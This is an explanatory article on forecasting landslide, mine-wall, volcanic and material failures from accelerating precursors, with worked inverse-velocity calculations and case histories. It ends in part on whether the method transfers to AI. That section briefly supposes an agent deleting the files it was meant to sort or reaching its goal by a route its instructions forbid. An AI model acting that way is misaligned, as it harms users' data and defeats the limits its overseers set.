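# Forecasting time to failure from accelerating precursors, and whether it transfers to AI

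## What is a failure forecast from accelerating precursors?

Failure forecasting from accelerating precursors refers to methods for estimating when a slope or mine wall will collapse, a volcano will erupt, or a material under load will break. A precursor is a measurable change that comes before a failure and that people might use to warn of it. The most common is ground movement, though volcanologists also track small earthquakes and escaping gas. Things under load often move or crack faster and faster before they break. If the acceleration follows a regular pattern, one can extend that pattern forward to estimate when the failure will happen.

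The Swiss village of Brienz/Brinzauls stands on a large landslide. One part of it above the village, known locally as the Insel ("island"), moved much faster than the ground around it, and in March 2023 it began to accelerate. The authorities evacuated the village between 9 and 12 May, according to *Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse* (Loew, Huwiler and colleagues, 2023). The slope had still not collapsed on 31 May, when the American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2023) relayed the monitoring team's view that two weeks of linear acceleration made extrapolation difficult, and that the outcome could range from a series of rockfalls to the whole mass coming down together. Around 1.2 million cubic metres of rock and debris finally slid on the night of 15 June and narrowly missed the village. An old heap of fallen rock at the foot of the Insel probably caused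 the delay, according to *The Brienz/Brinzauls talus brake* (2026), a release on the German science news service idw. The moving mass slowed as it pushed into the heap, sped up when a new sliding surface formed lower down, and then repeated the cycle.

So the people watching were right that the slope would fall but wrong about when. In November 2024 the residents had to leave again, with debris moving at about 25 centimetres a day, according to DW's *Swiss village prepares to evacuate after landslide warning* (2024). Swissinfo reported that they could return after 62 weeks because the movement had dropped off. Anyone watching an accelerating slope therefore has to ask whether it will fall, as well as when.

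### The stages of creep

Creep is deformation that goes on over time under a constant load, most of it permanent. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli, in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, a review of the field, give the classic account. In primary creep the material yields quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In secondary creep it moves at a steady rate. Tertiary creep is the last stage, in which movement speeds up, and the moment at which it begins is the onset of acceleration. (Some researchers doubt that the steady stage is a stage at all. In brittle materials, they think, it may just be the stretch where a slowing process and a quickening one overlap.)

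Tertiary creep ends in rupture on the textbook curve, but on a real slope the speed can either keep rising until the mass collapses or rise for a while and then fall as the slope settles into a new equilibrium. The two outcomes can look much the same early on, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject. The textbook curve also assumes a constant load, but rain, meltwater and excavation usually change the load on a real slope.

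Most landslide warnings in use are based on the trigger rather than on movement. If past slides in a district tended to follow rain above, say, 50 millimetres in an hour, the authorities issue an alert when the gauges reach that figure. This method covers a whole region cheaply, but it usually can't identify which slope will fail. For a single slope, Intrieri and colleagues regard displacement and speed as the most reliable measurements, because they bear directly on its stability. But the landslide researcher Dave Petley, writing in Nottingham Trent University's *Why do landslides occur and can we predict them* (2026), describes the number of cases in which movement patterns allow a prediction of time and place as "very limited", and considers the patterns poorly understood.

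### From railway walls to mine radar

The method began at the Japanese National Railways, where M. Saito ran the soil mechanics laboratory in the 1960s. The railway's lines often passed under unstable ground. It could slow its trains when a slope started to move, but it couldn't keep them slow for months, so it needed to know when the slope would fail. Saito and a colleague had loaded soil samples until they crept to rupture, and had found that the faster the steady creep, the shorter the time left until rupture. Saito's *Forecasting the Time of Occurrence of a Slope Failure* then checked this rule against real slopes. Under the rule, a tenfold increase in the creep rate cuts the remaining time to roughly an eighth. The stated margin is a factor of almost four in each direction, so a forecast of ten days covers anything from two and a half days to thirty-nine.

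It was still good enough to be useful. On 30 September 1960 a narrow crack appeared in the roadbed of the Ooigawa Railroad, beside a retaining wall 16 metres high and 140 metres long. Surveyors measured the wall every five days from then on. It moved a little at first, then much faster at a constant rate, and faster still after 9 December. The railway stopped traffic at 10:30 on 13 December. At 4:05 the next morning the middle 37 metres of the wall fell.

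But the rule needed a steady rate, so it stopped working once a slope began to accelerate, when the newest measurements should have mattered most. Saito called this a "serious contradiction" and tried to fix it in a 1969 paper, *Forecasting Time of Slope Failure by Tertiary Creep*. Saito's method takes three moments separated by equal amounts of slope movement and calculates the failure date from the shrinking time intervals between them. Tsunaki and Yoshida (1983), in *Experimental Study on Landslide Movement Using an Apparatus for Model Test*, wrote that this was by then the most widely used approach, but that it did not always give the right answer.

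Teruki Fukuzono made the idea much easier to use by plotting inverse velocity, which is one divided by the speed. In *A Method to Predict the Time of Slope Failure Caused by Rainfall*, Fukuzono (1985) built large model slopes out of loam and sand, sprinkled artificial rain on them until they collapsed, and recorded the surface movement throughout. In the final stage, the acceleration rose with the speed in a regular way. As failure approaches, inverse velocity falls towards zero, often along a nearly straight line, and the point where the extended line meets the time axis is the forecast failure time. A graph of speed rises steeply instead, which shows that the slope is getting worse but not when it will fail. If the slope is stabilising, the inverse velocity line turns up again. Fukuzono (1990), in *Prediction of Failure Time of a Slope by Reciprocal of Mean Velocity*, described a prototype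 meter that did the calculation in real time.

In 1988 Barry Voight kept the form of Fukuzono's equation but replaced displacement with any measurable quantity that tracks the approach to failure, such as tilt, fault slip, seismic energy or the rate of gas emission. This general form is the failure forecast method. Intrieri and colleagues note reports that it works for ice, metals, concrete and polymers as well as for rock and soil. They add that Voight applied it successfully to a 1982 eruption of Mount St Helens, but only after the eruption had happened. They also say that people handling landslide emergencies rarely use the general equation, because it has two constants to estimate, and prefer Fukuzono's straight line.

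At least one mine forecast a slope failure long before the industry took up inverse velocity. Engineers at the Chuquicamata mine in Chile saw old cracks in the east wall of the pit start to open in December 1967, installed instruments across the area, and predicted the date of the failure about five weeks in advance. Kennedy, Bratt and colleagues (1972), in *A Case Study of Slope Stability at the Chuquicamata Mine, Chile*, report that the mine rerouted its trucks and trains, lost two and a half days of work and had no injuries. When Rose and Hungr presented inverse velocity to mining engineers in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, they observed that the industry seemed to have largely overlooked it for about twenty years. They cited three large failures, of 1 to 18 million cubic metres, that had been predicted with it between two weeks and three months ahead. Measurement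 also improved with the slope radar that the monitoring company GroundProbe introduced in 2001. Cabrejo (2021), writing for that company in *Failures in Open-Pit Mines and Uncertainty when Predicting Collapses*, says that mines had been combining radar with inverse velocity for almost a decade.

A pit is a good place for this kind of work. Zavodni and Broadbent (1980), in *Slope failure kinematics*, found that serious instability in a pit almost always comes with cracks opening gradually behind the crest, which leaves time to start measuring. The mine also has a strong reason to pay for the instruments, because a missed collapse can kill people and a needless evacuation stops production.

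### The vocabulary of warning

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. It was about seventeen and a half hours at Ooigawa and about five weeks at Chuquicamata. Whether a lead time is long enough depends on what has to be done before the failure.

A hindcast is a forecast computed after the event, with the outcome known. Much of the published evidence consists of hindcasts, often openly described as such. *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time* (Voight and Cornelius, 1991) shows how its method "might have been used" to predict eruptions at Mount St Helens and at Redoubt in Alaska. Hindcasts are useful, but they make the method look better than it would in live use, because the analyst already knows when the failure happened. Saito's 1969 paper, for example, applies its new rule to the landslide whose record had suggested it, which buried a railway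 line at Asamushi in July 1966. The estimates made in the last three days are within a day of the actual failure time if the analysis starts from the first day of measurements, but off by two days if it starts two days later. Someone forecasting live would not have known which starting point to trust.

An alarm is false if the failure does not follow within a stated time limit. Without a limit, no alarm could be shown to be false, because the failure might still come. The 2023 collapse at Brienz came about five weeks after the evacuation, so a forecast of collapse within two weeks of the evacuation would have been false, while a forecast of two months would have been correct.

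A missed event is a failure that no alarm preceded. On 26 August 2026, a huge mass of rock broke off the mountain Langtang Lirung in Nepal and set off a destructive debris flow and flood. *Precursory movement for the Langtang Lirung landslide in Nepal* (Petley, 2026) compared satellite images from two weeks before and the day before, and found surprisingly few signs of the coming collapse. Yet *Precursory deformation for the 26 August 2026 Nepal landslide* (Petley, 2026) had already discussed a paper showing that the slope may have deformed measurably beforehand. These findings can both be true. A precursor gives no warning if nobody is measuring it, and finding it afterwards is another hindcast.

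Negative cases are monitored cases in which failure never came. They get less attention than collapses, but we can't measure false alarms without them. Saito (1965) mentions "many more examples" of slopes that did not fail despite long observation, and describes one above a new railway tunnel that was monitored with instruments for eight months. It can be hard to say when a case has become negative. At Brienz, a red hazard zone has been in force since 2017, and Crucitti (2026), in *Brienz GR bleibt noch lange in der roten Gefahrenzone*, reports that the canton's natural hazards commission expects it to last at least another ten years.

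The base rate is the share of watched cases that end in failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments watch 1,000 slopes and 10 of them collapse in a year. An alarm that catches 9 of the 10 and goes off wrongly on only 5 per cent of the others would go off nearly 60 times, and about 50 of those alarms would be false. The rarer the failure, the larger the share of alarms that are false, even if the alarm's detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

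### What would count as failure in an AI system?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict and produce text. The best-known chatbots run on language models. Developers make a language model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. The copies they save along the way are called checkpoints. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Today it is usually a language model with access to tools, and it might open files, run programs and browse websites over many steps, with little or no supervision.

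People rarely disagree about what counts as failure for a hillside. Intrieri and colleagues define it as complete collapse. But mine engineers have found they need a second, operational definition, because a pit wall can move a long way while work continues safely below it. The definition needs far more care for AI, because people use "failure" to mean at least three different things.

One is the arrival of a dangerous capability, for example the point at which a model can break into well-defended computer networks without expert help. The natural precursor here would be a run of benchmark results from successive models. But a capability gain is not itself a breakdown. Nothing in the model has given way; it is doing what its developers built it to do, and doing it better. Whether harm follows depends on who has access to the model and on what safeguards stand around it. The date is also partly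 a matter of choice. Everyone in Brienz could agree on the night the Insel came down, whereas the day a capability becomes "dangerous" depends on where somebody has drawn the line. The same caution applies inside a training run. A model may pick up a skill abruptly between two checkpoints, and that is a sudden change without being a collapse. (Training runs do sometimes break down in the ordinary engineering sense, with the model's errors shooting up, but that is a separate problem.)

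Failure can also mean that a running model goes wrong. For example, an agent might delete the files it was supposed to sort, get stuck repeating a useless step, or reach its goal by a route its instructions forbid. This kind of failure is the most similar to a slope's, because there is one system, observed over one stretch of time, and often an identifiable moment when things went wrong. Agents are also easier to study than slopes in one respect, since developers can run an agent thousands of times and collect as many negative cases as they like. The drawback is that failure can come quickly, because a run may last minutes and a single step may do the damage.

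The last meaning of failure is that misbehaviour becomes common or severe across many models, or many copies of one, in use at once. Here the precursor is a rate, such as incidents per thousand tasks, and the closer comparison is with rockfalls across a mountain range than with one slope. A rising count may only mean that more people are using the systems, so a forecaster needs to know the number of tasks as well as incidents. Each new release also replaces the system being measured halfway through the curve, which no slope forecaster has had to deal with. Somebody also has to decide in advance what rate or severity would count as failure.

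## How is a failure date calculated from inverse velocity?

The link that Fukuzono found between a slope's speed and its acceleration shortly before collapse takes the form of a simple law. With v for speed and t for time, it is:

dv/dt = A·v^α

The left side is the acceleration. The constant A scales the acceleration, and the exponent α controls how steeply it rises with speed. When a slope's speed doubles, its acceleration doubles if α is 1 and quadruples if α is 2.

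That difference decides whether there is a failure date at all. For any α above 1, integrating the law gives:

1/v = [A(α − 1)(t_f − t)]^(1/(α − 1))

Inverse velocity reaches zero at time t_f, when the speed on the fitted curve becomes infinite. This is called a finite-time singularity, and forecasters use its date as the failure date. Real slopes never reach infinite speed, and *Towards Landslide Predictions* (2003) warns that the infinity is "not to be taken literally". It marks the change from accelerating creep to outright sliding, where the inertia of the moving mass matters and the law no longer applies.

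When α is 2, the formula reduces to 1/v = A(t_f − t), which is Fukuzono's straight line. When α is between 1 and 2, inverse velocity follows a sagging curve that flattens as it nears zero. When α is above 2, the curve bulges upwards and drops steeply at the end. When α is 1, the law gives exponential growth, v = v₀·e^(At), where v₀ is the starting speed. Speed then grows by the same percentage every day and never becomes infinite. When α is below 1, speed grows more slowly still.

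### A worked example

Suppose a slope moves at 10 millimetres a day on day 0, 12.5 on day 2, 16.7 on day 4 and 25 on day 6. The inverse velocities are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04 days per millimetre. They fall by 0.01 each day, so A is 0.01 per millimetre. At that rate the inverse velocity will reach zero four days after day 6, so the forecast failure date is day 10. Under the same law the slope would move at 50 millimetres a day on day 8, 100 on day 9, and 1,000 about 2.4 hours before failure.

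An exponential fitted to only the first two measurements would give 15.6 millimetres a day on day 4 and 19.5 on day 6. On day 4 the real slope is moving only about 1 millimetre a day faster, a difference that instrument noise could easily hide. The gap is obvious by day 6, but by then more than half of the time before failure has passed.

The exponential gives a failure date only if the forecaster chooses a speed that counts as failure. Intrieri and colleagues describe how Zavodni and Broadbent did this in 1978. In six slope failures, the speed halfway in time between the onset of acceleration and the collapse averaged 7.2 times the speed at onset. If growth is exponential, the speed at collapse is 7.2 squared, or about 52, times the speed at onset. With onset at day 0, the exponential in the example reaches that speed on about day 35. But the halfway ratio varied a good deal among the six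 slopes, and lowering or raising it by one standard deviation moves the date to day 29 or day 40.

The straight line is also sensitive to small errors. If the instrument reads 10 per cent low on day 6, a line through the last two points gives day 11.7 instead of day 10. If it reads 10 per cent high, the line gives day 9.1. Fitting all four points brings the forecast from the low reading back to day 10.6. But the slope may have been behaving differently when the older points were recorded, so adding more of them doesn't always improve the forecast. Most practical advice about the method concerns this trade-off.

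### Other formulas for the date

Saito's 1969 method needs no speeds at all, only the three moments t₁, t₂ and t₃ that mark off equal amounts of movement:

t_f = (t₂² − t₁·t₃) / (2·t₂ − t₁ − t₃)

The slope in the example moves 69 millimetres between day 0 and day 5, and another 69 by day 7.5. Putting 0, 5 and 7.5 into the formula gives 25 divided by 2.5, which is day 10 again. Each 69-millimetre step takes half as long as the one before it, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 10. Intrieri and colleagues note that the method uses displacement directly, so it avoids the extra noise that calculating speeds adds. It still assumes that α is 2.

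Mufundirwa and colleagues rearranged the straight-line law in 2010 into what they called the SLO method, short for "slope":

t·v = t_f·v − B

The forecaster multiplies each speed by the time of its measurement and plots the product against the speed. The slope of the line is the failure date. In the example the products are 0, 25, 66.7 and 150, and they rise by 10 for each extra millimetre a day, so the date is again day 10. B is 1/A, here 100 millimetres. The fastest and most recent measurements lie furthest along the plot and so have the most influence on the line. The method hasn't replaced Fukuzono's. *Landslide time-of-failure forecast and alert threshold assessment* (Segalini, Valletta and Carri, 2018) cites a comparison by Intrieri and Gigli in which this method generally did worse than both Saito's and Fukuzono's.

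Voight's version replaces the infinite speed with a finite speed at failure, v_f:

t_f = t + [v^(1−α) − v_f^(1−α)] / [A(α − 1)]

This always gives an earlier date, but often only slightly earlier. In the example, the date moves from day 10 to day 9.9 if the slope fails at a metre a day, and to day 9 if it fails at 100 millimetres a day.

All of these need a value of α, either estimated or assumed. Fukuzono also derived a relation that doesn't. In terms of speed and acceleration it is:

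v / (dv/dt) = (α − 1)(t_f − t)

For any α above 1, speed divided by acceleration falls to zero in a straight line. Hao, Yang and Elsworth (2017), in *An accelerating precursor to predict "time-to-failure" in creep and volcanic eruptions*, tested an algebraically identical formula on granite blocks under constant load and on records from two eruptions. The calculated eruption dates were less than two days early, though these were hindcasts. But acceleration is the rate of change of a rate of change, so it is even noisier than speed. In the granite tests, the ratio fluctuated so much during the steady stage that the researchers did not calculate it there, and it followed a straight line only close to failure.

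The relation also implies that a straight line through the inverse velocity gives the wrong failure date when α is not 2. A tangent to the curve reaches zero after (α − 1) times the time actually left. A forecaster using it would predict half the remaining time if α were 1.5, and a fifth too much if α were 2.2, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### The values of α and A

Fukuzono's model slopes gave values of α between 1.5 and 2.2. In the table of published values that Intrieri and colleagues compiled, most are close to 2 and nearly all lie between about 1 and 3. However, four of the five values from landslides on cut slopes covered with sprayed concrete are below 1, where the law gives no failure date. α can also change over time at a single site. At the Vajont landslide in Italy, Voight found 1.0 three years before the collapse and 2 near the end. Several studies of volcanoes suggest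 that α rises from about 1 to about 2 as the rock fractures. The estimate can also depend on the amount of data. For the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, Hao and colleagues list a value of 3.3 from three data points and 2.1 from seven.

A varies far more, by over four orders of magnitude, though not all published values are comparable because its units change with α. In the straight-line fits by Segalini and colleagues, A was 0.0007 per millimetre for the Xintan landslide in China and 0.15 for a slide in clay at Selborne in England. Ten days before failure, those values correspond to speeds of about 140 millimetres a day at Xintan and 0.7 at Selborne, so a speed that would be alarming on one slope may not be on another.

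Estimating α from the data seems better than assuming it is 2, but the example slope shows why this is difficult. If we have only the measurements from days 0, 2 and 4, a curve with α = 2 passes through all three and predicts failure on day 10. Two other curves pass through the first and last measurements and narrowly miss the middle one. The curve with α = 1.5 misses it by less than 2 per cent and predicts failure on day 17.7, while the curve with α = 3 misses it by 3 per cent and predicts day 6.25. A 3 per cent error in one measurement is therefore enough to hide whether the slope will fail about two days after day 4 or nearly two weeks after it.

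Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *On prediction of slope failure time with the inverse velocity method*, compared straight-line and curved fits on 55 past landslides and found the straight line more stable and more accurate. They traced some of the trouble with the curved fits to two numerical problems. Sometimes the fitting program stops at a saddle point, a combination of values that looks like the best fit when varied in some directions but not in others. In other cases, very different combinations of A, α and date fit the data almost equally well, so a tiny change in the measurements moves the date a long way. The straight line had neither problem in their cases, and they recommend it over the curve.

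I think this supports using the straight line as a forecasting tool, but it is only weak evidence that α is 2.

 

Fixing α leaves two unknowns instead of three, which by itself makes a fit steadier. The evidence that α is close to 2 is also less independent than it looks. Segalini and colleagues found α within 0.2 of 2 in 24 of 26 past landslides, but they calculated each failure date with a straight line before adjusting α, which probably biased α towards 2. Their fits also supply 25 of the values, nearly half, in the table by Intrieri and colleagues.

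### Smoothing out the noise

A 1-millimetre error in a daily reading is 1% of the movement when a slope moves 100 millimetres a day, but 50% when it moves 2 millimetres a day. Inverse velocity is therefore noisiest early on, when a forecast would be most useful. The usual remedy is a moving average, which replaces each speed with the mean of the last few speeds.

In *Guidelines on the use of inverse velocity method*, Carlà, Intrieri and colleagues (2017) tried this on records from four Italian collapses: a rockslide at Mount Beni, the Vajont landslide, a slope of volcanic debris on Stromboli and a stretch of medieval town wall in Volterra. They compared the raw speeds with averages over three and seven measurements. The table gives the error of the final forecast for four of the records.

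| Record | Raw speeds | Average of 3 | Average of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Beni, gauge 1-2 | 4.5 days early | 1.1 days early | 4.3 days late |
| Mount Beni, gauge 15-13 | about 8 days early | about 8 days early | 2 days early |
| Stromboli | no reliable forecast | 0.4 days late | 1.7 days late |
| Volterra | no reliable forecast | no reliable forecast | 0.5 days early |

No single amount of smoothing works best in every case. The longer average produced a usable line at Volterra, where the raw data showed no clear trend. At gauge 1-2 on Mount Beni, it made the forecast more than four days late and delayed detection of the onset of acceleration by a month. An average always lags because it mixes the current speed with older, slower ones. Carlà and colleagues advise little or no smoothing for fast slopes, and running a short and a long average side by side for slow or noisy ones. All of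 these results are hindcasts, though.

The same difficulty affects a newer comparison. Masood, Verma and Raju (2025), in *Development of a filtered inverse velocity method analyser*, used radar data from three Indian coal mines and an older Australian record. They preferred exponential smoothing, which gives older measurements less and less weight, although Carlà and colleagues had found it unsatisfactory at Mount Beni. But their program picks the best filter by checking which forecast comes closest to the last measured time in the record, which can't be done while the slope is still moving.

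### Choosing where the line starts

The law describes only tertiary creep, so the forecaster has to decide when tertiary creep began. Starting the fit too early can give a failure time that has already passed, as happened in one of the granite tests by Hao and colleagues when the fit included the early data. Using only the most recent measurements avoided this.

A common rule, from Carlà and colleagues, puts the onset of acceleration at the moment when a short moving average of the movement rises above a long one. Slope radar measures many points at once, and their movements increasingly differ from one another before a collapse. *Selection of onset of acceleration points and failure time prediction of landslides* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the onset at the moment when this spread begins to grow sharply. At a coal mine slope that collapsed at 07:50 on 18 June 2024, the moving averages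 crossed at 21:09 the evening before, and the spread began to grow sharply at 01:31. Forecasts based on the earlier onset were wrong by up to 26 per cent and mostly put the collapse too late. Forecasts based on the later onset were close to the actual time and mostly early, but the mine would have had about four hours less to act on them.

At another of their mines, the spread indicated two onsets of acceleration. After the first, the slope sped up briefly and then settled, so they left that onset out of the forecast. Someone monitoring the slope that afternoon would have had to wait to see whether it would settle or keep accelerating.

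The acceleration can change pace even after a genuine onset. Engineers call this a trend update and usually fit a new line from that point. In *Online accelerating precursor identification and dynamic probabilistic prediction for rock slope failures*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) found two such changes in the last three months before the 1991 Jimingsi landslide in China. Lines through the first two stretches gave poor failure dates, but a line through the last gave a good one.

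Researchers disagree about how far to trust the newest forecast. Rose and Hungr recommend updating the forecast constantly. Intrieri and Gigli, whose work Intrieri and colleagues summarise, found that the newest forecasts usually drift too early or too late, and that an average of all forecasts since the onset can do better. Averaging makes sense if the forecasts differ because of noise, but if the slope has really changed pace, the average still includes outdated forecasts. It is hard to tell at the time which is happening, so Chen and colleagues' suggestion to run several forecasts from different starting points seems sensible.

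### From a date to a range of dates

A single date doesn't show this uncertainty, so many forecasters now give a range. The simplest is the failure window that Carlà and colleagues proposed. The forecaster fits one line to the short average and another to the long one. Each line gives a failure date, and the window starts before the earlier date and ends after the later one, in each case by half the gap between them. If the lines give day 10 and day 12, the window runs from day 9 to day 13.

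Manconi and Giordan used a bootstrap instead, as Intrieri and colleagues describe. A computer draws a random sample from the measurements, with some repeated and others left out, fits a line and records the predicted failure date. It does this 1,000 times, and the window covers the middle 90 per cent of the dates. This accounts for scatter around the line, but it doesn't test whether a straight line is the right shape, because all 1,000 fits are straight lines.

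That omission has a large effect. Chen and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as measurements arrive. They calculated 95 per cent ranges for the failure dates in a database of 70 rock slope failures, using all the data up to the last measurement. When they allowed only for scatter in the measurements, the actual date fell outside the range in 16 cases, when three or four would be expected. When they also allowed for the typical error of the method itself, this happened in only one case. But they had estimated that error from the same 70 failures, so some of the improvement was guaranteed.

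They also tried three landslides from outside the database. At Jimingsi, the wider range first included the true failure date 37 days before the landslide, about a week earlier than the narrower range did. At Zhouzhi, also in China, the central forecast was still wrong after the final measurement, but the range contained the true date.

Laboratory work suggests that using a different precursor might improve forecasts more than fitting the same one better. Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers*, stretched 39 sheets of paper under constant loads until they tore. Bayesian forecasts from the stretching alone became reliable only in about the last 10 per cent of a sheet's life. In one 61-second test, a brief spike at around 30 seconds made the forecast jump to almost immediate failure until the spike passed.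 The team then used the timing of the faint sounds that paper makes as tiny cracks form, and those forecasts were roughly right after only 10 per cent of the sheet's life. However, they relied on starting assumptions taken partly from earlier tests of the same kind, including roughly how many cracking sounds to expect before a sheet fails, and landslide forecasters seldom have comparable data from near-identical hillsides that have already collapsed.

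## Why does damage speed up before a collapse, and when does it not?

In the paper-tearing tests, the damage itself made the cracking sounds. Most explanations of accelerating precursors start with how one small break makes the next more likely.

### How one break leads to the next

Load can't cross an open crack, so it goes around and concentrates at the crack's tip. *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* (2018) describes how the crack grows by a small step whenever the stress at its tip exceeds what the rock can bear. The longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip and leaves less along its sides, so the next step takes less extra stress from outside and comes sooner. If the overall load stays high, the time between steps keeps shrinking until the crack grows uncontrollably. Other researchers have explained the acceleration by stress corrosion, in which chemical reactions weaken the rock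 at the crack tip. The paper argues that the growing concentration of stress can cause the same acceleration without the rock weakening.

A bundle of fibres has a similar feedback, which we can work out by hand. Suppose 1,000 fibres hang side by side and share a load equally. The weakest breaks under almost no load, the strongest holds 1 kilogram, and the strengths of the rest are spread evenly between. If the bundle carries 260 kilograms, each fibre takes 0.26 kilograms, so the 260 weakest break. The 740 survivors then carry 0.35 kilograms each, which breaks another 91. The following rounds break 49, 33, 25, 22, 20, 20, 22, 26, 34, 52 and 98 fibres, and then the last 248 break at once.

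The bundle slows, steadies and accelerates, just as in the three stages of creep, although the load never changes and no fibre gets weaker with age. With 240 kilograms the outcome is different. The first four rounds break 240, 76, 35 and 19 fibres, and the breaking then dies away with 600 fibres intact. Anyone counting breaks over those four rounds would think that both bundles were settling down. (In real bundles the neighbours of a broken fibre usually take most of its load, which makes the collapse more abrupt.)

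*Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* also suggests why α seems to rise from 1 to 2 before some eruptions. Early on, the rock stores most of the added stress elastically, like a spring, and the daily number of small earthquakes grows exponentially. Once the rock can store no more, all further stress goes into cracking, and the earthquake rate can then follow the α = 2 curve towards a definite date. The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat appeared to do this in 1995, after 350 years of quiet. Its earthquake rate grew exponentially from January to July, held steady at about 17 a day from mid-August to the end of September, and accelerated again in November. The curve fitted to the first two weeks of November goes to infinity on about the 15th, the day the volcano erupted. But the fit was made after the eruption, the three stretches come from different data sets, and the network gained seismometers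 in late July.

### Acceleration without fracture

A slope can also speed up without breaking anything, if it slides on a surface that already exists. Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues, in *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, treated the moving mass as a rigid block on an incline. They borrowed a friction law from earthquake research. Laboratories have measured it at speeds from about a hundredth of a millimetre to nine metres a day, which is roughly the range of landslides before they collapse:

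μ = μ₀ + a·ln(v/v₀) + b·ln(θ/θ₀)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, v is the speed, and θ describes how much of the two surfaces is in contact. The symbols with a zero are reference values. Contacts strengthen while the surfaces rest against each other, and sliding replaces them with new, weaker ones. So a rise in speed increases friction directly, to a degree set by a, but also reduces it by renewing the contacts, to a degree set by b.

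If b is larger than a, faster sliding means less friction, and the block can run away. Its speed near the end is

v = (a·D/b) / (t_f − t)

where D is roughly the size of the bumps on the surfaces. Inverse velocity then falls to zero in a straight line, as in Fukuzono's experiments, without any cracking. If a is larger than b, friction rises with speed and the model allows no runaway. But the block can still accelerate for a while if its contacts are strong enough at the start, before it levels off at a steady speed.

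The material partly determines which of these happens. At low temperatures, the friction on bare granite falls as sliding speeds up, whereas friction in the loose crushed rock that lines many sliding surfaces tends to rise, at least until pressure compacts the material. Helmstetter and colleagues fitted their model to two landslides. The fits placed Vajont, which accelerated for 70 days before it collapsed, in the runaway class, and La Clapière in France, which sped up for decades and then slowed, in the stable class. Both fits were hindcasts, so they don't show that anyone could have told the two apart in time.

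On a real mountainside, sliding and cracking happen together. In *Gravity-Driven Instabilities*, Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk (2009) replaced the single block with many blocks joined by springs that gradually weaken and snap. The result depends on which process is faster. When the springs last much longer than the sliding takes to develop, the mass sticks and slips for a time and then accelerates as one piece. When the springs fail much sooner, the lower part breaks up into separate sliding blocks. When the two take about equally long, a large crack opens across the slope, separating a stable upper part from an unstable lower part. A single forecast date makes most sense when the mass moves as one piece, and nobody could be sure that the slope at Brienz would do so.

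Friction and cracking can both produce α = 2, so a good straight line on the graph isn't enough to tell them apart. The slope is more likely to recover if the cause is friction, because surfaces in contact regain strength when the sliding slows, while cracked rock doesn't mend soon enough to help the people below.

### Uneven materials give more warning

The fibre bundle gave plenty of warning because its fibres varied widely in strength. If all the strengths were instead between 0.9 and 1 kilogram, a load of 900 kilograms would break nothing, but 901 kilograms would break all the fibres in three rounds of 10, 91 and 899. If the fibres were identical, they would all break together.

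Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2014), in *Heterogeneity*, tested whether real materials behave this way. They powdered a standard glass and heated it at 675°C for up to 32 hours, so that the grains fused into blocks with 10 to 45 per cent pore space. They then squeezed each block at a constant rate, near the temperature at which the glass begins to soften, and recorded the cracking sounds. For blocks with more than 20 per cent pore space, the failure forecast method predicted the time of failure to within 15 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the error rose to more than 100 per cent. They attribute this to cracks starting at pores, so that a material with few pores has few ways to release energy in small amounts before it breaks.

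In *Forecasting the failure of heterogeneous magmas* (2015), Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues went on to test synthetic magmas. They report that very uneven magmas always failed close to the forecast time, while nearly uniform melts were very hard to forecast. They also say that volcanologists fail to predict eruptions more often than they succeed, even in hindcasts, and suggest that differences in the magma explain some of this. Magma can also change as it rises. In eruptions that produce obsidian, such as Chaitén in Chile in 2008, fractures repeatedly open, fill with fragments and disappear, so the same magma's failure might be easier to forecast at some times than at others.

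The glass tests are good evidence on this point because the blocks were made of one material and differed mainly in their pores. The 20 per cent boundary applies to that glass, and we shouldn't expect the same boundary in a hillside. Hillsides are full of joints, old cracks and weak layers, which may be one reason the method works on them as often as it does.

### What the method depends on

Together, the theory and the experiments suggest four conditions for a useful forecast:

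- The load has to be roughly constant, or to build up steadily. *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* treats the failure forecast method as a special case of a broader relation, which applies when stress builds up at a constant rate.
- Many small breaks have to come before the large one, as they did in the porous glass.
- One process has to dominate, which the heap of fallen rock at Brienz prevented.
- The instrument has to follow the damage. Before an eruption on the flank of Kilauea in Hawaii in February 1972, small earthquakes increased exponentially while the ground went on tilting at a steady rate. Someone plotting only the tilt would have had no acceleration to extrapolate.

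The Kilauea eruption poses another problem for the method. It began almost immediately after the exponential stage ended, so even the earthquake counts never followed a curve from which a failure date could be calculated.

### When there is little warning

A failure can follow the law exactly and still leave almost no time to act. When α is 2, the time left once a slope reaches speed v is 1/(A·v). Suppose a monitoring team first notices movement at 10 millimetres a day. With the value of A fitted to the Xintan landslide, 0.0007 per millimetre, the team would have about 143 days before failure. With the value from the clay slide at Selborne, 0.15, it would have 16 hours. If a stiff rock face had an A of 5, an invented value, the team would have 29 minutes.

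The amount of movement shrinks in the same proportion. With each tenfold drop in the remaining time, the slope moves 2.3/A millimetres, which is over 3 metres at Xintan, 15 millimetres at Selborne and less than half a millimetre on the invented rock face. All three slopes accelerate, but detecting this on stiff rock requires a very sensitive instrument that is already in place and reports every few minutes. Faillettaz and colleagues suggest that the law may hold from years before a collapse down to the last tens of minutes. In the final seconds other processes take over, such as frictional heat raising the water pressure in the sliding layer.

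Some failures have no build-up to measure, because the cause arrives all at once. An earthquake or a cloudburst can bring down a slope that was not accelerating the day before. A slope close to its limit needs a smaller shock to fail, but nobody can predict from its movement when the shock will come.

### Earthquakes

Seismologists tried the same kind of law on large earthquakes. They called the proposed precursor accelerating moment release (seismic moment measures an earthquake's size). *An observational test of the origin of accelerating moment release* (Mignan, Bowman and King, 2006) describes it as a progressive increase in seismic activity over a wide region around the place where the large earthquake will start. Several studies over the previous 15 years had reported it.

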